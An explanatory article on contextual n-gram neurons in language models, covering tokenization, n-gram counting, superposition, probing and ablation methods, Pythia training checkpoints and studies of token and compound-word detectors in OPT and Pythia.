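# Contextual n-gram neurons in language models and how they form during training

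## Background: tokens, neurons and n-gram models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Most language models are transformers, which contain thousands or millions of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, at every position in the text, and researchers can examine what in the text makes that number large. Some neurons respond to one particular word and some to a short run of words. Others respond to a kind of text, such as German or computer code, and stay active throughout it but inactive elsewhere. A contextual n-gram is a short run of words that the model recognises and continues only, or mainly, when a neuron in an earlier layer is active for the right kind of text. The best-studied example is a neuron for German text in a small model, Pythia-70M, together with the German word sequences that depend on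 it.

Such an arrangement could be useful for predicting what follows the letters "die". They usually spell a verb in English, but in German they spell an article, and a noun is likely to follow soon. Given only those letters, a predictor has to spread its probability over English and German continuations. A signal that the text is German removes most of this uncertainty.

Research on these neurons is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) connects this work with the hope of maintaining oversight of increasingly capable models and diagnosing their failures.

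### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model reads and predicts text as tokens, each of which is a word, a part of a word or a symbol. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to choose the vocabulary, starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare words as several. The Pythia models use a byte-pair tokenizer fitted to mainly English text, so a German word often splits into more tokens than an English word of the same length. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens (a unigram is one token, a bigram two, a trigram three), so one long German word can be a trigram by itself.

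Training consists of next-token prediction. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" and point out that "blue", "green" or "clear" could well come next, but hardly "refrigerator". A language model expresses this as a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss then measures how good the prediction was: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came, averaged over the text. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If the right token had probability 0.25, the loss at that position is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. At probability 0.5 it would have been 1 bit, and at probability 1 nothing. (Many papers use the natural logarithm instead, which turns the 2 bits into about 1.39 "nats".)

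### Inside a transformer layer

At each token position the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in Pythia-70M). The vector starts out as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table. Each layer then reads the vector and adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and earlier layers pass information to later ones through it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

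Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention moves information between positions: an attention head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from their streams, and adds the result at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the neurons. For a single neuron *i*, the formula that Gurnee and colleagues give for the whole layer comes down to

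$$a_i = \sigma\left(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot \gamma(h) + b_i\right)$$

where *h* is the residual stream that the MLP reads at that position, γ rescales it to a standard size, *b* is a learned constant (the bias), and σ is GeLU, a function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The neuron then adds its activation times its output weights, $a_i\,w_i^{\text{out}}$, to the stream.

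As a simplified example, consider a stream with two entries and a neuron with input weights (1, −1) and a bias of −1. If the rescaled stream is (3, 1), the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and GeLU turns it into about 0.84. If the rescaled stream is (1, 3), the sum is −3 and the activation is practically zero. The input weights therefore determine which direction in the stream activates the neuron, and the output weights determine what the neuron adds to the stream when active. With output weights (0, 2), the neuron adds about (0, 1.68) in the first case. This may raise or lower the scores of particular tokens directly, or alter what neurons and attention heads in later layers compute.

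The Pythia models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) run the attention and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so both take the same input and the MLP does not receive the output of that layer's attention. In the first layer, that input is only the current token's embedding. A first-layer neuron can therefore depend only on the current token, and any neuron that responds to a pair of tokens, or to a German passage, must be in the second layer or later.

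### Predicting by counting

Long before neural language models, engineers predicted words from counts. An n-gram model estimates the next token from what followed the last n−1 tokens in some corpus. In the standard form, which Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, set out for words,

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1}) = \frac{c(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i)}{c(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1})}$$

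where *c* is the number of times that a string occurs in the corpus. For a bigram model this is the count of the pair divided by the count of its first member.

Jurafsky, in *Language Modeling*, uses a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, twice before "am" and once before "do", so the bigram estimate of the probability that "am" follows "I" is 2/3, and the estimate for "do" is 1/3. The estimate for "Sam" after "I" is zero because that pair never occurs. If "I Sam" appeared in a new text, the loss on "Sam" would be infinite.

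These remedies are called smoothing. The simplest adds one to every count. If the end of a sentence counts as a word, the corpus has a vocabulary of eleven, and the estimate for "am" after "I" falls from 2/3 to (2 + 1)/(3 + 11), or about 0.21. The nine words that never followed "I" together receive 9/14 of the probability. Singh (2020), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, objects that add-one smoothing takes too much probability from the pairs that did occur. Backoff uses the bigram estimate where the corpus has too few examples of a trigram, and the unigram estimate where it has too few of the bigram. Interpolation mixes the trigram, bigram and unigram estimates in fixed or fitted proportions.

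Even with good smoothing, an n-gram model cannot use anything further back than the previous n−1 tokens. Jurafsky's example is a sentence about a computer in a machine room that "crashed", in which thirteen words separate the verb from its subject. An n-gram model can also miss which language a passage is in. A bigram model of a mixed corpus counts the English and German occurrences of "die" together, and it cannot use earlier text to tell them apart. This limit makes n-gram models a useful baseline for neural ones, especially because language models seem to learn short-range statistics of this kind early in training, as *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) argues.

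### More features than neurons

A model such as Pythia-70M has too few neurons to dedicate one to each n-gram worth knowing. Its published parameter counts imply 2,048 neurons in each of six layers, or 12,288 in all, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. That vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion different bigrams. Most of them never occur in real text, but the ones that do still far outnumber the neurons.

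Gurnee and colleagues use the word feature for a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being French or being a past-tense verb. A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. They admit that the distinction can be hard to draw, since it depends on what counts as a single feature. Polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several.

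Two neurons can represent three features in superposition. Suppose that one neuron activates for features X and Y, and the other for X and Z. Later layers can then tell the features apart: both neurons active means X, only the first means Y, and only the second means Z. But if Y and Z occur at the same position, both neurons are active, and later layers can't distinguish this from X. This confusion between features that share neurons is called interference, and it raises the loss. The increase depends on how often the features coincide, so rare features can share neurons with little effect on the loss. Gurnee and colleagues cite consistent results from toy models, in which the most common and important features have dedicated neurons and the many rarer features are increasingly in superposition.

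One reason to look at neurons before arbitrary directions in the residual stream is that the nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own. The residual stream has no such step, and its 512 entries need not correspond to anything in particular.

### Probes and the F1 score

To find a neuron for a given feature, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues limit their probes to at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, the probe amounts to a threshold on one neuron's activation. A probe for German text, for example, predicts "German" above the threshold and "not German" below it. Researchers try this on many neurons and keep the one that predicts the label best.

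Scoring needs some care. Let TP be the German items that the probe labels German, FP the other items that it wrongly labels German, and FN the German items that it misses. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A neuron that is above threshold on 900 of 1,000 German tokens and 100 of 1,000 English tokens has precision, recall and F1 all equal to 0.9. On the same balanced set, a classifier that always answers "German" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67 without using any information about the text. An F1 of 0.7 on this set is therefore little evidence that a neuron detects German. If only one token in ten were German, the same classifier would score about 0.18, so F1 values from sets with different proportions of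 German are not directly comparable.

Precision and recall are also informative separately. Low precision with high recall suggests a polysemantic neuron or a feature broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower feature, such as French nouns when the label is French. If English provides the only negative examples for German, a probe cannot distinguish a neuron for German from one for everything that is not English. Averaging activations over whole passages also hides differences, since neurons for French nouns and French verbs can both score well as detectors of French.

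### Zero and mean ablation

A probe can show that a neuron's activation correlates with German text, but not that the rest of the model uses that activation. To test this, researchers ablate the neuron by fixing its activation at a chosen value, then run the model again and compare the losses. If the probability of the correct token drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss at that position rises by 1 bit.

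Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some body of text. The two can give very different results. For example, a neuron whose activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1 carries almost no information about the text, but later layers have adapted to its constant contribution, so setting it to zero may considerably worsen the model's predictions. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only the variation, which is normally the part of interest.

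The mean, however, depends on the text used to compute it. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 0 on English text and near 3 on German text. The mean over English text is about 0, so replacing the activation with it removes the German signal. The mean over German text is about 3, so replacing the activation with it changes almost nothing on German text. An equal mixture of the two gives a mean of about 1.5, which the neuron may rarely produce on either language. The results of a mean ablation are therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which text was used to compute the mean.

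### The Pythia models

Most of the evidence on how these neurons form comes from Pythia, a suite of transformer language models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman and colleagues built it to study the training process. The original suite has 16 models, with two versions at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One version was trained on the Pile, which EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card describes as an English dataset from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books and program code. The other was trained on a copy without near-duplicates. Biderman and colleagues considered a multilingual corpus but decided against it, partly because they could not vouch for the quality of the available ones. The models therefore learned German only as a by-product.

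A training step is one adjustment of the weights. In Pythia, each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total. All models trained for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. That is a little less than one pass through the Pile and about one and a half passes through the deduplicated copy. Models trained on the same version of the Pile received the same data in the same order.

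Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints during training, each a copy of the weights at one step. The first is from step 0, before any learning. The next ten are log-spaced, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. There are therefore no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000.

The learning rate, which scales each adjustment, also changes over the run. It climbs from a small value to its peak during a warm-up phase. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), warm-up lets a model tolerate a higher peak rate and makes early training more stable. EleutherAI's configuration file for the deduplicated 70M model sets the warm-up at 1% of the run, or 1,430 steps, and the peak at 0.001. The rate then declines along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak.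 The standard 70M model has the same settings.

| Step | Tokens so far | Checkpoint | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | start of warm-up |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | yes | rising |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | yes | rising |
| 1,430 | 3.00 billion | no | peak, 0.001 |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | yes | falling slowly |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | yes | 0.0001 |

Warm-up ends between the checkpoints at 1,000 and 2,000 steps. If something changes abruptly between those checkpoints, the public checkpoints alone are not enough to tell whether it happened before or after the learning rate peaked.

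EleutherAI retrained the whole Pythia suite and replaced the first release in March 2023, adding the early checkpoints at the same time. Gurnee and colleagues used the first release, so a neuron they identify by number may not have the same role in the current models. The original suite has only one training run for each model because Biderman and colleagues judged repeated runs too expensive, estimating that 25 random seeds (different random starting points) would cost roughly 10 million dollars. *PolyPythias* (2025) later added nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These 45 runs differ in initial weights and data order, but their training dynamics were mostly very consistent, apart from a few outliers.

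## What it means to respond to a token in a context

Suppose a neuron in Pythia-70M is active on "die" in a German speech and inactive on "die" in an English one. The neuron may detect German text, and so would be active on the other words of the German speech too. It may depend on the two or three words just before "die", which differed between the speeches. Or it may respond only to the token "die" in German text. All three explanations fit both observations, so telling them apart requires testing the neuron on more inputs.

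*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduces the terms "context features" and "token-in-context features" by example. The definitions below are more exact. They are a working scheme, not a published standard, although several experiments use parts of it.

### Four kinds of dependence

A neuron's activation at a position depends only on the current token and the tokens before it. The four kinds of dependence differ in which changes to these tokens affect the activation.

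- The activation depends on the current token alone if any two inputs that end in the same token produce the same activation, and some other final token produces a different one. Such a neuron is a token detector.
- It depends on the last n tokens if any two inputs that share their last n tokens produce the same activation, and no smaller n has this property. An n-gram detector is a neuron of this kind that is active on one particular run of tokens but not on its parts alone.
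- It depends on a property of the surrounding text, such as being German, if exchanging tokens makes no difference while the property stays the same, and changing the property does make a difference. Such a neuron is a context neuron.
- It depends jointly on a token (or n-gram) and a property of the surrounding text if the token changes the activation by a different amount when the text has the property. This is a token-in-context response.

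No real neuron meets these conditions exactly. They hold within some tolerance on most text, and a claim about a neuron should include both the tolerance and the fraction of text on which they hold.

The definition based on the last n tokens also fails to distinguish between neurons when n is large. Pythia's sequences are 2,048 tokens long, so every neuron, including any German neuron, depends on the last n tokens for some n. The German neuron is distinctive because any German sentence can replace any other without affecting it.

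### The 2×2 test

To test for joint dependence, one needs text with and without the token, and with and without the context. For "die" and German this gives four cells:

| | German text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| "die" | $a(t,c)$ | $a(t,\bar c)$ |
| Another token | $a(\bar t,c)$ | $a(\bar t,\bar c)$ |

Each cell holds the neuron's average activation over many examples, and a bar means "not". The interaction contrast is

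$$I = a(t,c) - a(t,\bar c) - a(\bar t,c) + a(\bar t,\bar c)$$

Reordering the terms gives $[a(t,c)-a(\bar t,c)]-[a(t,\bar c)-a(\bar t,\bar c)]$. The first bracket is what the token adds in German text, and the second is what it adds elsewhere. If the two are equal, the contrast is zero.

To illustrate this with artificial neurons, let t be 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise, and define c the same way for the context. ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

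| Neuron | Both | Token only | Context only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(t) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(c) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(t + c) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(2t + 2c − 3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(t − c) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In ReLU(t + c), the token adds 1 whether or not the context is present. The neuron is still most active when both are present, so a researcher who looked only at its strongest activations might mistake it for a token-in-context neuron. ReLU(2t + 2c − 3) is active only when both are present, which brings the sum to 1. Either one alone brings it to −1, which ReLU turns into zero. ReLU(t − c) has a negative contrast because the context suppresses the neuron, as with one that responds to "die" outside German.

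A neuron can have a positive contrast and still respond to the token outside the context. For example, ReLU(t + c − 0.5) gives 1.5 for the token in the context, 0.5 for the token alone, 0.5 for the context alone and 0 for neither, so its contrast is 0.5. For a neuron to respond *only* to the token in the context, the other three averages must be close to zero, so all four are worth reporting alongside the contrast.

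The neurons in Pythia use GeLU, which curves smoothly around zero, where ReLU has a corner. With GeLU, the sum 2t + 2c − 3 gives about 0.84, −0.16, −0.16 and 0.00, so the contrast is 1.15. The sum t + c gives about 1.95, 0.84, 0.84 and 0, so its contrast is 0.27 instead of the 0 it has with ReLU, even though token and context still only add up in the input. A small contrast is therefore no evidence of a joint response. To count as evidence, the contrast has to be large compared with the activations, or with the same neuron's contrasts for random tokens and contexts.

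Neuroscientists make the same distinction for brain cells. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, contrast pure selectivity (the response depends on one variable), linear mixed selectivity (it depends on several, and their effects add up) and nonlinear mixed selectivity, where the response to a combination is not the sum of the responses to its parts. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes an experiment with two successive cues and four trial types. Its measure divides a cell's activity on each trial type by its total over all four, so a cell active on only one type scores 1 for that type, and a cell equally active on all four scores 0.25 for each. The highest score would be 1 for ReLU(2t + 2c − 3) and 0.5 for ReLU(t + c). *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices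 during sequential categorical decisions* instead uses the absolute difference between two selectivities, which is zero under additive mixing but doesn't distinguish a context that strengthens a response from one that suppresses it. According to Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, brain areas almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree, which is another reason to ask how large a contrast is as well as whether it differs from zero.

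Many of the comparable tests on language models concern sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers also call these directions features, a second meaning of the word. Like a neuron, such a feature has an activation value at every token, so the same table applies to it.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied one feature in layer 18 of the model Gemma 2 2B by inserting candidate tokens from the vocabulary into very short texts. No token activated the feature on its own, but 39 of 255,994 did so after the word "Despite". The feature's activation therefore depended on both the token and the context.

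Testing tokens on their own does not show how context changes a feature's response to them. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of the features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small could each be activated by a single token, but some of those features might respond much more strongly, or not at all, to the same token in a particular kind of text.

### Long n-grams and single decisive words

A bigram detector also passes the 2×2 test if the previous token counts as the context. Gurnee and colleagues used this design to look for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security". These neurons are active on the pair XY, but not on X followed by another word or on Y preceded by another word. An n-gram therefore differs from a token in context in what kind of thing c is, and the test cannot detect that difference.

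The problem is hardest with long n-grams. A neuron that is active on the last word of a ten-word stock German phrase may respond to exactly this phrase, or to that last word in any German text. Shuffling the earlier words while keeping the last word in place removes the phrase but leaves the text made of German words. If the neuron still responds, the response does not depend on the phrase. If it stops responding, the response may depend on the phrase or on grammatical German, which the shuffling also destroys. Replacing the earlier words with a different grammatical German passage distinguishes these two possibilities.

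Shuffling should move whole words rather than single tokens, since shuffled word fragments may not belong to any language. One can also estimate n by leaving the last k tokens in place, shuffling only what comes before them, and increasing k until the shuffling no longer makes a difference.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. To check that their German trigrams were not just the ends of longer phrases, they drew 20 tokens at random from the 100 most frequent German ones and appended the trigram. These tokens keep the context German without forming a longer phrase that could help the model predict. They measured the model's loss rather than the activation of a trigram neuron, so the result shows what the model can predict. To remove the German context, they set the German neuron to its average activation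 on English text rather than using random tokens from another language. So in the definition of a contextual n-gram, c stands for an active context neuron, which is not quite the same as German text.

*Tokenized SAEs* gives a rough idea of how many features respond to short n-grams. A minority of the layer-8 features responded to none of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens, and these features seemed more related to meaning. They may show a context or joint response, though a rare or longer n-gram could also explain them.

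Sometimes a single earlier word determines the context. In the example from Liu and colleagues, "Despite" could be the first half of a bigram, a word that matters at any distance, or a sign of a concessive clause. Moving "Despite" a few places back tests the bigram explanation, and replacing it with "Although" tests the concessive-clause explanation. The equivalent test for German text is adding one unmistakably German word to an English passage and removing it from a German one.

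Containing the word "Despite" is technically a property of the surrounding text, so a feature that depends on it meets the definition of a context response. The definition works only if one names the property that the activation depends on, which may be much narrower than the most obvious label.

### Holding the token fixed

A neuron can resemble a German neuron merely because German text contains German tokens. For example, a neuron might activate on "und", "nicht" and "der" wherever they occur. Its average activation would be far higher over a German passage than over an English one, so it would score highly on a probe that uses passage averages, even though it depends only on the current token.

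The fixed-token test takes a token that German and English share, such as "in", a name or a numeral, and compares a neuron's activation on it in text from each language. A context neuron's activation differs between the two, while the neuron for "und", "nicht" and "der" gives the same value in both. The token must be the same vocabulary entry in both texts, because a word with a space before it and the same word without one are often different tokens.

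Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison token by token, so they could show that one neuron is active on "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. A fixed-token test needs tokens that are frequent in both contexts, and these can be scarce. When Quirke and colleagues removed the tokens that were frequent in both German and English for a different measurement, they removed only 12 of the 200 most frequent tokens in each language.

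Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to features of Gemma 2 2B. They had GPT-4o write sentences that end in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. A feature for Spanish was only weakly active on a French or Korean noun alone. It was more active on the same noun after a Spanish sentence opening, especially in deeper layers, though still less than on a Spanish noun in that position. The feature's activation therefore depends on both the token and the context. A Spanish opening also lowered the French feature's activation on French nouns.

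The evidence comes from only five sentences per language. Also, comparing a lone noun with a noun after a Spanish opening doesn't separate the effect of Spanish from the effect of having any preceding text. Comparing a Spanish opening with an opening in a third language would isolate the effect of Spanish.

One can also keep the context fixed and insert the tokens. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) began with features that are more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without reasoning and measured how much the feature's activation rose. This compares the "token only" cell with the "neither" cell. Activation rose noticeably for 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

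So these features do not respond to context alone, but they could still respond to token and context jointly. A feature counted as at least weakly token-driven if inserted tokens raised its activation by 0.2 standard deviations, and a feature that rises so little in ordinary text could respond far more strongly to the same tokens in reasoning. Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that inserted tokens had not activated. They had a language model paraphrase the reasoning to remove the suspected wording and write other texts that had the wording but no reasoning. None of the 248 features responded to the reasoning itself. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down", which are longer than the inserted n-grams or activate the features only in a particular setting.

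### Triggers and predictions

The tests so far describe a neuron by its input. One can also describe it by the tokens it makes more likely, and the two descriptions may differ. Bricken and colleagues call these the "input" and "action" views. They found, for example, that a feature for "the" in mathematical prose is also active on adjectives that precede a noun. This looks like an error if the feature is read as a response to "the", but it is expected if the feature predicts that a noun phrase will continue.

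Liu and colleagues compared the triggers and effects of 215 features in Gemma 2 2B that had reliable descriptions of both. The two differed in meaning in 70.7% of cases. For example, one feature was active on words about tourism but raised the probability of place names such as "Malibu" and "Puglia". A language model helped sort the cases, and what counts as the same meaning is partly a matter of judgement, so the exact percentage matters less than the finding that mismatches are common.

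An English sentence such as "The German word for dog is" can help show whether a supposed German neuron detects German text or predicts it. The text up to "is" is English, but the next word should be German, so a neuron that becomes active at "is" fits the description "predicts German" better. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that unexpectedly switch to Chinese. The input to a Chinese-language feature rose over the tokens before the switch and peaked at the first Chinese token. Describing the feature as a detector of Chinese tokens would not account for this rise.

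### Correlation, computation and use

It takes separate experiments to show that a neuron's activation correlates with a joint condition, that the neuron computes the condition, and that the model uses the result, though the first claim is easily mistaken for the other two.

Recording activations on ordinary text and sorting them into the four cells is enough to measure correlation. One can then compute precision and recall, which Bricken and colleagues call specificity and sensitivity. A feature for Arabic script in their one-layer model was quite specific. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The feature was less sensitive, since it missed the common prefix "al-", on which another feature was active instead. But German and English texts in a corpus also differ in topic and layout, so a correlation with German may be due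 to either. Changing the language while keeping the token, topic and layout the same rules this out. Such an experiment can show that the activation depends on the language, but not where in the model the dependence arises.

A neuron may depend on the joint condition only because an earlier neuron has already computed it. Let u be the activation of the neuron ReLU(2t + 2c − 3), and let a neuron in a later layer compute ReLU(u). Both neurons have activations of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so we can't distinguish them by their activations, but we can by the sums that enter their ReLU functions. The earlier neuron's sums are 1, −1, −1 and −3, with a contrast of 0, so the token and the context contribute separately and the neuron itself combines them into a joint response. The later neuron's sums are already 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a contrast of 1, so it only passes on the earlier neuron's result.

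Measuring the contrast before and after the activation function can therefore support the claim that a neuron computes the condition. Ablating earlier components one at a time then shows which of them supply the token and which supply the context. The result is less clean in a real transformer than in the example, because normalizing the residual stream before it reaches the neuron can also create a contrast, and several neurons may share the computation.

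Ablating the neuron tests whether the model uses the condition, and the table should then show increases in loss. If later layers use "die in German text", ablation should raise the loss on the token after "die" in German and change little in the other three cells. A similar increase after every German token would suggest that later layers use only the information about the language.

Bricken and colleagues ran such tests because an autoencoder learns from activations alone, so its features could reflect patterns in the data that the model never uses. When they set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and they report that the text generated in such experiments matched their interpretation of the features. In *Qwen-Scope*, removing the Chinese feature's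 direction just before a switch to Chinese made such switches rarer, while removing the direction of an unrelated language feature, as a control, had almost no effect.

A weak effect is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues removed two French features from Gemma 2 2B, separately and then together. In some layers, removing both raised the loss on French text by clearly more than the sum of the separate increases. Each feature had apparently made up for part of the other's absence. Similarly, when ablating a neuron changes little, another neuron may carry the same information, and researchers have to ablate both together before concluding that the model does not use that information.

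## Neurons that detect tokens and short word sequences

Two studies from 2023 searched trained models for token detectors and n-gram detectors. In OPT, a family of models from Meta AI, thousands of neurons each respond to one word and its variants. But in Pythia, the neurons that respond to a compound word such as "social security" also respond to many unrelated word sequences. This difference matters for contextual n-grams because a German word sequence would be much easier to find and ablate if it had its own neuron than if several shared neurons represented it.

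### Keys, values and the previous token

Both studies discuss a view of MLP layers proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Geva and colleagues call a neuron's input weights its key and its output weights its value. They conjecture that each key captures one or more patterns in the text so far, and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that follow. On this view, an MLP layer resembles an n-gram table, except that the patterns need not be exact word sequences.

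Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the idea with "Eiffel Tower". The key is the sum of a direction for "Eiffel" and a direction for "Tower", and the value is a direction for being in Paris. If each word contributes 1 to the neuron's input and the bias is −1, the ReLU outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 when only one is.

A neuron can respond to the pair "Eiffel Tower" only after attention has copied information about "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower". In OPT and GPT-2, the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention of the same layer has written to it, so even a first-layer neuron can respond to a pair. In Pythia, a first-layer neuron cannot, because attention and the MLP run in parallel. Pythia also encodes positions inside the attention, so its first-layer neurons do not receive the token's position either.

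### Token detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons use ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero and nobody has to choose a threshold. The researchers recorded which neurons were active on each of over 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, program code and other sources. They then looked for token detectors in the lower half of each model, in three steps:

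1. Keep the neurons for which at most five tokens account for at least 95% of all activations.
2. Of these tokens, keep those on which the neuron is active at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Count the neuron as a detector if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

Step 2 sets a minimum recall and step 3 a minimum precision. Suppose a neuron activates 1,000 times, including 600 times on "weather" with a space before it, 250 on "weather" without one and 120 on "Weather". Together the three tokens account for 97% of its activations. If the neuron misses a fifth of the occurrences of "Weather", step 2 excludes that token. The other two account for only 85% of activations, so the neuron fails step 3. Step 2 also excludes neurons that depend heavily on earlier text, because they would miss many occurrences of their tokens.

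The 66B model has 5,351 such detectors, a small minority of its neurons, since a single layer has more than 35,000. Most detectors respond to variants of one word. For example, one detects "title", "titles" and "Title", and another detects "he", "him" and "himself".

Different layers mostly detect different tokens. Each layer of the 66B model has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together cover over 10,000, and most tokens detected in a layer have no detector in any lower layer. Larger models have more detectors, and those with at least 13 billion parameters have many in the first layer.

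In their appendix, Voita and colleagues report similar patterns for bigrams and trigrams. Neurons in larger models respond to fewer different n-grams, and each layer covers mostly new trigrams. The number of trigrams with a detector jumps at 30 billion parameters. A trigram detector can respond to up to 50 trigrams, while a token detector can respond to at most five tokens, and the criteria don't require a trigram detector to be inactive on parts of the trigram. A neuron that detects a rare token would also count as a trigram detector if that token follows only a few dozen different pairs of tokens. The trigram counts are therefore weaker evidence for n-gram detectors, as this reference defines them, than the unigram counts are for token detectors.

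### What the detectors add to the stream

Voita and colleagues projected the detectors' output weights onto the vocabulary to see which token scores each neuron raises and lowers. The detector for "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", as the key-value view would predict. It also lowers the scores of "weather" and "Weather", the tokens that activate it. Over 80% of the detectors in the study likewise lower the scores of their own triggers.

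Voita and colleagues interpret this as removal of information. The residual stream starts out as a representation of the current token and has to end up as a prediction of the next one, so the current token's identity eventually interferes with the prediction. But words seldom occur twice in a row, so lowering the score of "weather" right after "weather" improves the prediction whether or not information needs to be removed. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the OPT detectors simply as neurons that suppress repetitions. The output weights fit both accounts. To help decide between them, researchers could ablate the detectors and test whether later layers then retain more information about the current token.

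Other OPT neurons don't fit the key-value view. In the second layer of the 125M model, Voita and colleagues found ten neurons that are active at certain ranges of positions regardless of the text, and that together cover every position. The keys of these neurons match no textual pattern, and their values do not seem to favour any meaningful set of next tokens.

### Compound words in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues chose their compound words from the thousand most frequent alphabetical bigrams in the Pile's test set. They discarded bigrams in which one word made the other too predictable, then picked 21 that mean something different together than apart, such as "prime factors", "living room" and "social security". For each pair XY, they collected 2,000 passages of 24 tokens that end in XY, 4,000 that end in X and another word, and 4,000 that end in another word and Y. They then trained probes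 on the neurons' activations at the last token to distinguish the XY passages from the others. A token detector for "security" does badly on this task because it is also active on "airport security".

Many single neurons passed the probe test almost perfectly. On much more text, however, the same neurons were active on many unrelated n-grams. Neuron 111 in the second layer of Pythia-70M responds to "prime factors" but also to "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations are on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). The neuron would therefore look like a detector of "prime factors" to someone who ran only the probe, or of a German word to someone who looked only at those 20 examples.

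Three neurons in the same layer are each active on "social security" and mostly inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each also responds to other inputs, some more strongly than to "social security". But the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

For example, suppose each of the three neurons has an activation of 2 on "social security" and 5 on one other trigger, with a different trigger for each neuron that leaves the other two at 0. No threshold on a single neuron can pick out "social security". The three activations sum to 6 on "social security" and 5 on each of the other triggers, so a threshold of 5.5 on the sum picks it out. A neuron in a later layer can compute this sum with its input weights.

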